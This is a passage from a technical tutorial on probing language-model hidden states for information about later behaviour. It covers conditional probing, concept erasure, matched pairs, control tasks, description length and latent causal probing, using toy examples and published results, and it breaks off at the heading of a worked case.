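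Here the baseline is the current answer. If probes are scored by negative log loss, the gain over this baseline estimates the usable information that the hidden state adds for probes of the chosen type.

The more obvious method is to train one probe on the state alone and subtract the score of the current answer alone. This can give the wrong sign. Suppose the state in the invented data contains a flag for the 200 prefixes where the current and later answers differ. The flag is +1 if the later answer is yes, −1 if it is no, and 0 for the other 800 prefixes. Suppose also that a linear probe can't extract the current answer from this layer. Such a probe gets the 200 exceptions right and half of the others, which makes 60 per cent. The current answer alone gets 80 per cent, so the state appears to be 20 points worse than the answer. But if we code the current answer as +1 or −1 and give the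 probe both inputs, the sum

$$\text{current answer} + 2 \times \text{flag}$$

has the right sign for all 1,000 prefixes. The gain is 20 points.

Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real models. They probed for a word's part of speech in ELMo, an earlier language model with two layers above its word vectors. With the simple subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information than the word vectors, and the second had 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the apparent decline between the layers. In RoBERTa, which has twelve such layers, they found that the deeper layers mainly lost information that the word vectors already had. For names and sentiment, conditioning on the word vectors didn't change the trend across RoBERTa's layers.

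A gain is the difference between two estimates, and either can be wrong. If the baseline probe is poorly trained, the estimated gain is too large because it includes what a better baseline could have explained. Pimentel and colleagues show that the true gain in mutual information is at least the estimated gain minus the baseline's fitting error. With a yes-or-no answer as the baseline, this error is easy to keep small, because the best baseline is a table of how often each later answer follows each current one. The larger risk is that the probe on the state, which may have thousands of inputs, overfits, making the estimated gain too small or even negative.

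Conditional probing also depends on how the probe can combine its inputs. Suppose the state contains a bit C, and the later answer is yes exactly when C equals the current answer. A linear probe that receives the current answer and C as separate numbers can't test whether they are equal, so it shows no gain. Training a separate linear probe for each current answer would work, because the later answer matches C in one class and is its opposite in the other. But each probe then trains on only part of the data, and their success supports a slightly different claim, because the rule applied to the state now depends on the current answer.

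### Erasing the current answer

Another approach is to remove the current answer from the recorded states and train the probe on what remains. Belrose and colleagues developed a standard method for this in *LEACE* (2023). They prove that a linear probe can't predict a label better than a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every value of the label. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average state. If all the classes have the same average state, the probe's average output is the same for each class. With a convex loss, such as log loss, always giving that output would do at least as well on average as using the probe.

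Their method makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \bar{h})$$

Here h̄ is the overall average state, W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and P picks out the directions in which the rescaled states correlate with the label.

LEACE makes the average activations for each answer equal, but their distributions can still differ. Suppose that one activation is −1 or +1, equally often, when the current answer is yes, and always 0 when it is no. Both averages are already 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the activation gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in two dimensions, where a nonlinear boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. Even a linear classifier can beat chance in the one-dimensional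 example. If the two answers are equally common, predicting yes whenever the activation exceeds 0.5 is right 75 per cent of the time. LEACE's guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

Erasure also causes trouble when the current and later answers are correlated. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, a for the current answer and f for the later one, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. In the unbalanced data, LEACE removes a and replaces f with f − 0.6a.

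| Current answer | Later answer | State before (a, f) | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | (1, −1) | −1.6 |
| No | Yes | (−1, 1) | 1.6 |
| No | No | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

The average for each current answer is now zero, as intended, but the four values all differ, so a nonlinear probe can still recover the current answer. The sign still gives the later answer, but the signal has shrunk from 1 to 0.4 for the 80 per cent of prefixes where the two answers agree. With some noise in the states, a linear probe might now miss a signal it would have found before, so a low score after erasure doesn't necessarily mean the signal was absent to begin with.

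He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for correlated yes-or-no labels. If erasure succeeds among prefixes with the same later answer, their average state is m₁ when that answer is yes and m₀ when it is no, regardless of the current answer. Prefixes with a current answer of yes then have the average 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀, and those with a current answer of no have 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀. If erasure also succeeds overall, these two averages are equal, so m₁ must equal m₀ and no linear signal about the later answer is left. Erasing the current answer from unbalanced data must therefore either destroy the linear signal for the later answer or leave the current answer linearly detectable within some group of prefixes that share a later answer. They tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes and found such remaining within-group signals in all four after LEACE.

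Balancing the data before fitting the eraser makes a and f uncorrelated, so LEACE removes only a and the conflict is avoided. If balancing is impractical, He and colleagues offer a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each class of the label to be preserved, which in the example would remove a and keep f. Because this variant uses the later answers, the researcher should fit it on training data only. Both versions guarantee erasure only on the data used for fitting, so a linear probe's failure on that data is not evidence about new data.

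*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes two useful checks: fitting separate linear probes for the erased label within each class of the other label, and fitting a small neural network. If the network can still recover the current answer, a nonlinear probe for the later answer can use it too. Stronger erasers may remove more than the answer. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a label became steadily harder to recover as the paper's method kept fewer dimensions of the vectors, but the discarded dimensions may also contain information about later behaviour. Balanced data or matched pairs are therefore safer than erasure for a study with a nonlinear probe. Researchers also use erasure to test whether a model relies on some information, which requires running the model on the altered states.

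### The same answer with different confidence

Two prefixes can have the same most likely answer and still differ in how confident the model is. Suppose the most likely answer is yes for every prefix in a data set, but the model gives yes a probability of 0.95 when the later answer will be yes and 0.75 when the later answer will be no. A probe that detects only the current confidence can then predict the later answer with 100 per cent accuracy, even though the current answers all match.

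Matching within a loose tolerance doesn't remove the shortcut. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two current responses is about 0.042 nats, so a tolerance of 0.05 nats would keep all of these pairs. The remaining differences matter if they predict the later answer. To test this, a researcher can train a predictor on the current output probabilities alone. If it beats chance on held-out prefixes, the matching is incomplete. The researcher can then match more closely on the features that predict the later answer, or include the current probabilities in the baseline for conditional probing.

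Conditioning on the current answer can remove too much at the final layer if it uses the probability of every token. The model computes each token's score from the last hidden state, and the vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the state has numbers. The full list of probabilities therefore generally determines the state, apart from its overall scale, which the model has already normalised away. Once the full list is known, the state can add almost nothing, whatever it contains. Using only the probabilities of the permitted answers avoids this.

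The choice also affects what a result means. The value of B may slightly change the model's confidence in A, and a probe could detect B through that change. This is a finding if the question is what the state holds beyond the chosen answer, but a leak if the question is what it holds beyond everything the current output reveals. Reporting the gain over both baselines is therefore worthwhile.

### What matching leaves in the state

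Two prompts with different later answers must differ in their text, and matching their current answers doesn't remove that difference from the hidden state. A probe that separates the two prompts may have detected only, for example, that one contains the digit 1 and the other the digit 5.

The researcher can, however, control which features of the text occur with each later answer. If the generator uses one template mostly when B is large, or names one character Anna only in stories where a later update succeeds, the probe can learn the template or the name. Likewise, if prompts with a later answer of yes tend to be longer, the last token's position predicts the answer, and that token's hidden state may reflect its position. Each of these features should be equally common with every later answer, and a text baseline can show whether any still predict the answer.

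Matching can even create a shortcut. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The current question is whether they are equal, and the later operation is to report B. Over all prefixes, knowing A does not help predict B. But among the prefixes where the current answer is no, B is always the opposite of A, so a probe that detects only A can predict B perfectly. The current answer depends on both registers, so fixing it makes them dependent on each other. With values from 0 to 9, the problem almost disappears, since knowing that B differs from A rules out just one value. Researchers should therefore check the data for shortcuts again after matching.

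### The same future in different words

Matched pairs test whether a probe separates states that should differ. To test whether it also ignores differences in wording, Ma and colleagues build groups of prompts, called lexical anti-collision groups, that express the same underlying state and query through different templates. Every prompt in a group should have the same response signature, so the probe should make the same prediction for all of them.

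A study needs both the wording test and the matched-pair test. A probe that always predicts the same response passes the wording test but fails on matched pairs. If a probe has memorised particular phrases, it might pass on matched pairs but give different predictions when the same facts appear in another template.

Before the probe can pass these tests, the model's own signatures must differ within matched pairs and stay similar under rewording. Ma and colleagues point out that if matched pairs had nearly identical signatures, the task would reduce to predicting the current answer. If rewording changed the signatures a lot, they would partly measure wording. Computing the signature distance within matched pairs and within rewording groups shows whether either problem is present.

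Ma and colleagues also replace the symbols in their prompts at random, so that names no longer go with particular answers. The scores of probes based on surface form fell from roughly 76–88 per cent to roughly 25–34 per cent, close to the paper's "lexical-control floor". Names and other surface features were evidently a strong shortcut in the original prompts, and the drop shows that renaming removed it. Showing that the hidden states contain anything else would also require a probe on them to keep its score after the renaming.

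Renaming may also make the task harder for the model. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests how well language models predict a running program's responses after someone edits its code or stored data. Zhang replaced the names of functions and classes in 210 scenarios with neutral labels such as "op00". The accuracy of one model, Kimi K2.5, fell by 2.7 points on the responses that the edit changed (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 4.6). Zhang notes that the new labels also removed helpful words such as "withdraw", so the drop reflects reliance on meaningful names in general and not only familiarity with particular software. Researchers running a probing study should therefore collect the model's later responses again after renaming.

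### Counting only predicted changes

Many later operations don't change the answer. If the operation is "add B to A, then report A" and B is 0 in three quarters of the prefixes, repeating the current value of A gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time.

Zhang found a shortcut of this size in CTE-Bench. The benchmark has 255 scenarios with 40 later calls to the program in each, which gives 10,200 responses to predict. Always giving the response of the program before the edit is right for 75.7 per cent of them. Four language models that saw the correct earlier responses scored lower, between 61.8 and 75.1 per cent. But on the 2,476 responses that the edit changed, the models scored between 54.3 and 61.7 per cent, while the shortcut is always wrong.

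Zhang also left out an early test that asked models for the program's stored values after the edit, because models could score by copying values they had already seen. A design note proposes running the same calls without the edit, recording the resulting value, and counting a correct prediction only if it differs from that value. The same rule works for a probe on hidden states. For an operation that updates the reported register, the value to compare against is the current answer.

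A prediction counts if it is correct and differs from the no-change value, which is possible only when the true value has changed. Dividing the number of these predictions by the number of changed cases gives the fraction of changes the probe predicted correctly. Dividing it by the number of times the probe predicted a change gives the fraction of those predictions that were correct.

A probe that predicts a change everywhere would score well if tested only on changed cases. Zhang therefore pairs each scenario with one that has the same program, earlier calls and later calls, but an edit that changes none of the responses. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 wrongly predicted a change in 21.2 and 24.7 per cent, respectively, of their readable answers to these scenarios with unchanged responses. Zhang reports this result alongside the score on changed responses because a model can do well on unchanged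 ones by ignoring edits.

### What matching costs

Balancing the invented data by discarding prefixes left 400 of the original 1,000. The current and later answers agree for half of these, compared with 80 per cent of the original set, so the remaining prefixes are no longer typical. A probe that is right 60 per cent of the time where the answers agree and 90 per cent where they differ would score 75 per cent on the balanced data but only 66 per cent on the original data. The balanced score is better evidence that the hidden state contains useful information beyond the current answer, while the original score shows how well the probe would work in practice.

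Matched pairs narrow the population further because they exist only where the model gives the same current answer to both prompts and different later answers. Such pairs are hard to find in ordinary text, so researchers usually generate them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that all their task families come from structured generators, and that even their test on an unseen family is more controlled than open-ended conversation or tool use. A probe that succeeds on short register programs may fail on a long dialogue, where the relevant facts are spread over many turns. Conditional probing doesn't require pairs, so researchers can also run it on natural prompts, where the mix of cases is closer to normal use but the features of the text are harder to control.

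## Training linear and nonlinear probes

Probes take little compute to train. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports training 1,272 small neural-network probes in about 50 minutes on an H200, a data-centre chip. A researcher can therefore try many layers and settings on the same recorded states. Some of these may score well by chance, and the steps below are ordered so that this does not inflate the final score.

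### The steps in order

The researcher first standardises the activations. If activation j has mean μ and standard deviation s over the training states, its standardised value is

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

The validation and test states use the same μ and s. A linear probe with unrestricted weights could make the same predictions without this scaling. But researchers usually penalise the squared weights so that the probe fits less noise, and the penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 100 and another has 0.1. To move a score by one point per standard deviation, they need weights of 0.01 and 10, and the penalty on the larger weight is a million times higher. After standardising, both need a weight of 1. Standardising also magnifies activations that hardly vary, which may contain little except rounding noise, so it is better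 to drop them.

The next choice is the target. It can be a single class, such as the digit the model outputs after the later operation, or the model's whole output distribution, which also records its confidence. If the possible answers change from prompt to prompt, like the names in a story, the target is one item from a list of candidates. The researcher fits the probe by minimising the cross-entropy plus the penalty:

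$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_y p_i(y)\ln q_i(y) + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here p is the target, q is the probe's prediction, n is the number of training states, W contains the probe's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the target is a single class, p is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

When the target is a distribution, even a perfect probe has a cross-entropy above zero. If the model answers 4 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, the probe's minimum cross-entropy is 0.325 nats. Subtracting this minimum leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) fits linear and nonlinear probes to full distributions by minimising this divergence, and trains another probe to recover the network's raw inputs from the same states.

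The researcher then fits a probe for each combination of layer and penalty strength on the training families, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the validation families. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks for each estimate, chose the one with the lowest validation loss, and reported its loss on the test data. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed coding agents for properties such as whether the current program passes its tests. They kept all runs of a task in the same split and chose the probe's settings by validation AUROC.

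Finally, the researcher freezes the probe and runs it on the test families once. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reported accuracy on the same data used to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) built on that paper's code but reported test accuracy, which Voita and Titov considered more reliable for this reason. If the researcher changes the probe after a disappointing test score, the test families have become validation data, and the study needs new test families.

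Random starting weights also affect a neural network probe's score. With one random seed, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.48 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 97.31 on the second. With another seed, it scored 97.38 and 97.48, which reverses the order. Comparing layers with similar scores therefore requires training the probe with several seeds.

### Three probes

Multinomial logistic regression is the standard linear probe. It has a weight vector w and a constant b for every possible answer y:

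$$q(y \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_y\cdot h + b_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(w_{y'}\cdot h + b_{y'})}$$

where h is now the standardised state. The step that exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum is the softmax.

A two-layer network first computes a set of hidden units, which are weighted sums of the activations with negative values set to zero:

$$q(\cdot \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\max(0,\,W_1h+b_1)+b_2\big)$$

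A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe with one layer of hidden units has two layers of weights. Hewitt and Liang call it MLP-1, and others call it a 1-layer or a 2-layer MLP, so the number in the name may count either hidden layers or layers of weights.

A bilinear probe scores each candidate c against the state. If e is a vector that describes the candidate, such as the hidden state at the place where its name appears, then

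$$q(c \mid h) = \frac{\exp(h^{\top}Me_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(h^{\top}Me_{c'})}$$

The matrix M is the same for all candidates, so the probe can score names that never appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe to find which word in a sentence a given word depends on grammatically. Their candidates were the words of the sentence.

A bilinear probe is linear in the state for any one candidate, but it can have far more parameters than a nonlinear network. With states of 1,536 numbers, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and ten possible answers, logistic regression has 15,370 parameters and a network with 256 hidden units has 396,042. A bilinear probe whose candidate vectors also have 1,536 numbers has 2,359,296, or more than 200 for each of the 10,600 training prefixes in the study by Ma and colleagues. Writing its matrix M as the product of a 1,536 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,536 matrix reduces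 this to 30,720. Hewitt and Liang limited some of their probes in this way.

The later operation needs similar care. Suppose a researcher appends a code for the operation to the state and trains one linear probe for the whole bank. The scores are then

$$Wh + c_k$$

where operation k contributes only the constants c. The probe reads the same directions of the state for every operation, so it can't read A for "report A" and B for "report B". Training a separate linear probe for each operation solves this, but gives no prediction for an operation left out of training. A probe that multiplies the state by a description of the operation, as the bilinear probe does with candidates, can at least attempt one.

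### What a probe can work out for itself

A linear probe may miss information that the model stores in another form. A network may find that information, but it may also carry out the later operation itself. Suppose the state encodes the two registers separately, with u·h = A and v·h = B, and the model has not added them. One hidden unit can do the addition:

$$\max(0,\,(u+v)\cdot h) = A+B$$

The second layer then only has to pick the matching total. Training can find these weights because every example is labelled with the correct sum. The trained probe will then predict the response to "add B to A, then report A" on new prefixes, but its success shows only that A and B can be read from the hidden state.

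Using a linear probe doesn't solve the problem for ordinary addition, since a linear probe can add too. It does help if the registers wrap around at 10, so that 7 + 5 gives 2. Consider the four cases in which each register contains 0 or 5. The answer is 0 when the registers are equal and 5 when they differ, and as with the equality question, no linear probe can get all four right from separate codes for A and B. A network needs only three hidden units to compute the wrapped sum:

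$$\max(0,\,A+B) - 10\max(0,\,A+B-9) + 10\max(0,\,A+B-10)$$

For 7 and 5, this gives 12 − 30 + 20 = 2. A linear probe's success on wrap-around addition is therefore better evidence that the model had already combined A and B, even if only incidentally, than its success on ordinary addition.

The penalty on the weights can also determine which property a probe learns. If a second feature is always 0 in the training data, the labels "the first feature is present" and "exactly one of the two is present" are identical there and differ only when the second feature appears. Linear probes can detect both properties in the toy network of *Compressed Computation* (2025). Calculated from the weights in the paper, the sum of squared weights is about six times as large for "exactly one", so a penalised probe would tend to learn "the first feature is present" instead.

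Many recent studies mainly use linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) chose them because a nonlinear probe might solve the task on its own, and found that nonlinear probes scored higher but led to the same conclusions. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a neural-network probe improved on a linear probe by less than 1 per cent on average across six properties of Sudoku grids. The paper adds that linear probes are more practical because a neural-network probe gives no single direction to remove from the hidden state in a later experiment. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes the success of linear probes to the model's architecture.

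*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that some information, including parts of syntax, needs a nonlinear probe, so researchers should ask which nonlinear probes are principled. Its criterion is that the set of available probes should stay the same after an affine change to the states, meaning a linear map plus a shift. However, a family of probes that meets this criterion could still include a small network that adds two registers. A study of later behaviour should report results for both a linear probe and a network, and use the checks that follow to explain any gap between them.

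### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Their main task was to predict a word's part of speech from ELMo's states. They also made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a verb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

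| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags but 21.6 points better on the random ones. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely hurt its performance on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

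A control task can change a study's conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* trained network probes to recover a model's answer from its states. On a task about the colours of objects, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses in 82 to 88 per cent of cases across six models. With control labels, the figure was 88 to 99 per cent, and for every model it was at least as high as with the real labels. Without the control, the paper would have counted the answer as decodable in all six models.

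Control labels work only if they carry over from the training data to the test data, as when a word keeps the same random tag in both. Silva and colleagues permuted their labels at random and retrained, and AUROC fell to 0.50. They took this as confirmation that the signal was in the states and not an artefact of the probe's capacity. But nothing learned from permuted labels could help on new tasks, so a probe of any capacity would score about 0.50. The check can expose a leak between the splits, but it doesn't measure what the probe can learn by itself. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the training and test sets for short word sequences share no sequences, so the control labels don't carry over there either. The control score is negative, which makes selectivity higher than the real score.

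Register studies face the same difficulty. They keep every wording of a register state in one split, so a random label for each state would never carry over to another split. The researcher can instead draw a random label for each value of A, each template or each position, all of which recur in every split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for positions in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks the link to individual questions. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B, so they detected more than position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly moved whole sequences of labels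 from one input to another, and its control probes scored only as well as position alone would predict.

Selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can read the control property from the states. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on random tags at ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent at the second, presumably because words are harder to identify from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the states came from a randomly initialised model, and concluded that control accuracy reflects the states as well as the probe. Selectivity can be negative when word identity is easier to decode than the real label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports for two measures of sentence structure.

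Control tasks have a more serious limit when the probe predicts later behaviour, because they measure a probe's ability to memorise but not its ability to calculate. The three-unit network for wrap-around addition is far too small to memorise random answers for 100 register states, so its selectivity would be high even though it would do the addition itself.

### The case for the most accurate probe

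Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. If H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T, measured in the same units as the probe's cross-entropy, then the information in the states R satisfies

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - \text{cross-entropy of the probe}$$

Suppose the later answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits, and a neural-network probe has 0.2. The linear probe's result implies that the states contain at least 0.4 bits of information about the answer, and the neural network's implies at least 0.8. The higher bound is closer to the true value, so on this view the researcher should always use the probe with the best held-out score. Whether the probe extracted the structure or learned the task does not affect the bound, and this view treats the distinction as a false dichotomy.

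They also object to control tasks. The best solution to one is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in the training data, and the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, but they see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language. They still want a baseline, so they use control functions of the state. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that randomising the labels and randomising the states are equivalent forms of control.

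The bound is correct, but the hidden states almost surely preserve the whole prompt, so the amount of information in them matters little here. The answer can be easier to extract from some layers than from others, and a restricted probe provides evidence about this. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal how a model structures its information, but they point out that the number of layers in a network is a poor measure of ease of extraction.

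### Description length

Voita and Titov measure ease by how quickly a probe learns. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. In the first block, every label costs log₂K bits, where K is the number of possible answers. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and its predictions make the next block cheaper. A label to which the probe gave probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. Both sides retrain after each block. If block i ends at label t_i and q_i is the probe trained up to that point, the total over S blocks is

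$$L = t_1\log_2K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 q_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

The researcher only has to add up the losses, not build the code. Suppose we have 800 states with yes-or-no labels and train the same kind of probe on two layers.

| Labels | Layer X: bits per label | Layer X: total | Layer Y: bits per label | Layer Y: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
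| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All | | 290 | | 410 |

Both probes end with the same loss, so comparing them at the end of training would show no difference. But the code for layer X is 120 bits shorter because the probe on that layer needed fewer examples. Encoding the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. In a register study, each block should contain whole families, and it makes sense to average the total code length over several random orders because it depends on which families come first.

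On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, Voita and Titov's network was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the real tags had a shorter code (173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random tags). Across ten network sizes, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second version of the code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results.

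In the register example, description length can help distinguish a layer that stores the result from one that stores only the inputs, when the operation is hard to learn. A network probe should need few examples if the layer stores the wrapped sum directly, but if the layer stores only A and B, the probe also has to learn the wrapping rule. For ordinary addition the difference may be small, because in both cases the probe only has to find one weighted sum.

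### Probing an untrained model

Another comparison keeps the inputs and the probe but replaces the model with one that has random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained network on top. A linear probe on that network's states got 96.3 per cent of the part-of-speech tags right, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 per cent on the two trained layers. Most of the accuracy therefore did not depend on what those layers had learned.

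In Voita and Titov's comparison, the probe scored 97.8 per cent on the trained first layer and 95.7 on the random one, but the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Trained states gave shorter codes in nearly all of their seven tasks. An exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For ELMo's second layer, the code that includes the probe's weights was 56.8 kilobits long with trained states and 54.3 with random ones.

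*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) shows why the comparison matters for intermediate results. Its transformers learned to find one digit of a number N written in base B. A person might do this by dividing N by a power of B, rounding down and taking the remainder. Linear probes recovered both the quotient and its rounded value with a mean R² of 0.96, but some of these intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable before training. The paper also reports predictions of them from the raw inputs, another useful baseline for a register study. If an untrained model or the register values A and B alone give the same score as the trained states, the probe provides no evidence that training produced a representation of the sum.

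### Predicting states of a program not yet written

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used probes to look for what a model itself was about to produce. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. In the training text, five pairs of grids precede each program, showing the states before and after it runs but none of the states in between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new examples.

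The probes were trained on hidden states recorded while the model wrote and averaged over layers. They predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces an obstacle. The robot's "current" state is the one that results from the instruction the model is about to write. Probes were also trained to predict its states one and two instructions later. Each score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies, in per cent.

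| Predictor | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Repeating the true current state | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only one result for the future beats the baseline of repeating the current state, by 1.7 points. But that baseline is hard to beat because it uses the true current state, which the probes don't have. If the largest probe repeated its own estimate of the current state, and its errors were unrelated to whether the state later changes, it would score roughly 0.823 × 0.756, or 62 per cent, two steps ahead. It actually scores 77.3 per cent, which suggests that the hidden states contain some information about the future.

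The information that lets a probe predict future program states need not be a plan. The prompt includes the target grid, which the program has to produce, and near the end of a program, the program state two steps ahead may be that grid. A probe could then predict it from what the hidden state encodes about the prompt. A researcher could test this with conditional probing, using the true current program state and the target grid as the baseline.

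### Changing what the instructions mean

Jin and Rinard also considered whether the hidden states merely list the instructions and the probe learns to execute them. To test this, they kept the recorded hidden states but reran the same programs under different rules. In the "flip" version, "turn left" turns the robot right and "turn right" turns it left. In the "adversarial" version, all five instructions change their meaning. They then trained new probes to predict the resulting program states. They reasoned that if the hidden states only listed the instructions, a probe should learn the original and altered rules equally well.

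| Probe for the current state | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new rules, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned something about the original ones. This control works better than random labels for probing later behaviour, because the probe must still calculate under the made-up rules. The small drops for the largest probe network also show how much it could work out by itself. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) summarises the study as showing that intermediate states are decodable without supervision on execution traces. The language model was trained without that supervision, but the probes were trained on those states.

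The same researchers later found faults in the design. Two of the five instructions place and pick up markers, which doesn't change the robot's position or direction, but under the adversarial rules they turn the robot, so the new states may simply be harder to predict. The prompts also showed the final grid produced by the original rules, which favours the original labels.

### Latent causal probing

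Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, set out conditions under which such a comparison is fair. Let M be the real rules and M′ the made-up ones, and let acc(X, Y) be the probe's expected accuracy when the language model trained on text from rules X and the probe trains and is scored on states from rules Y. The contribution of the language model's training is

$$\text{acc}(M,M) - \text{acc}(M',M)$$

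Measuring this directly would mean training a second language model on text from the made-up rules. Changing only the probe's labels is much cheaper, and gives acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′). They call M′ a valid baseline if

$$\text{acc}(M',M') \ge \text{acc}(M,M) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{acc}(M,M') \ge \text{acc}(M',M)$$

Under the second condition, the low-compute difference subtracts at least as much as the high-compute one, so it can't exceed the model's true contribution. If the low-compute difference is positive, the true contribution is positive too. The first condition gives the same guarantee with the two sets of rules exchanged, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which set counts as real.

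To meet the conditions, they rotated the meanings of "turn right", "turn left" and "move" and kept the marker instructions unchanged. Neither set of rules is harder, because the training programs use all the instructions equally often, and renaming the actions and mirroring the grid turns one set into the other. They also used random programs instead of the model's own and replaced the final grid in the prompt with the initial one.

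The language model's contribution was still positive for all their probes, but much smaller than the raw scores. For states at program lengths that the training text had shown as final grids, the larger network scored about 51 per cent, and its score fell by about 15 points under the rotated rules. At other lengths it scored about 58 per cent but lost only about 7 points, so the higher raw score came with less evidence of what the model had learned. These differences are lower bounds on the model's contribution, so the rest of the score may not all come from the probe.

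Swapping only left and right gave a difference of about zero. Jin and Rinard think this is because the labels stay similar, since the swap mostly mirrors the robot's path. The same swap gave a positive difference in their earlier study, where the final grid was visible. That grid may explain part of the earlier result, although the probe's training settings also differed between the studies. They add that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough to support the hypothesis, and a zero from another doesn't count against it. With several baselines, though, a researcher should allow for one coming out positive by chance.

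A register study can borrow the method by swapping "increment" and "decrement" in the labels while keeping the recorded states. But nobody can confirm the two conditions for a model trained on ordinary text, because the words differ in frequency and use, and no second model exists that learned English with their meanings exchanged. The drop in score is then suggestive, but the guarantee doesn't apply. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) makes the corresponding change to the model's input by keeping the programs fixed and stating new rules for them in the prompt, then tests whether the model's answers follow the new rules. A researcher can record hidden states there too, and check whether the predictions of a probe trained under the old rules change with the model's answers.

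## A worked case: probing for the path a model did not choose

Jin and Rinard's probes predicted program states that the model was about to produce. Sion instead looked for a state on the route that the model rejects, which never appears in the output. The study went through three designs, and simple checks run alongside the probe exposed the faults in the first two.

### The puzzle and its first target

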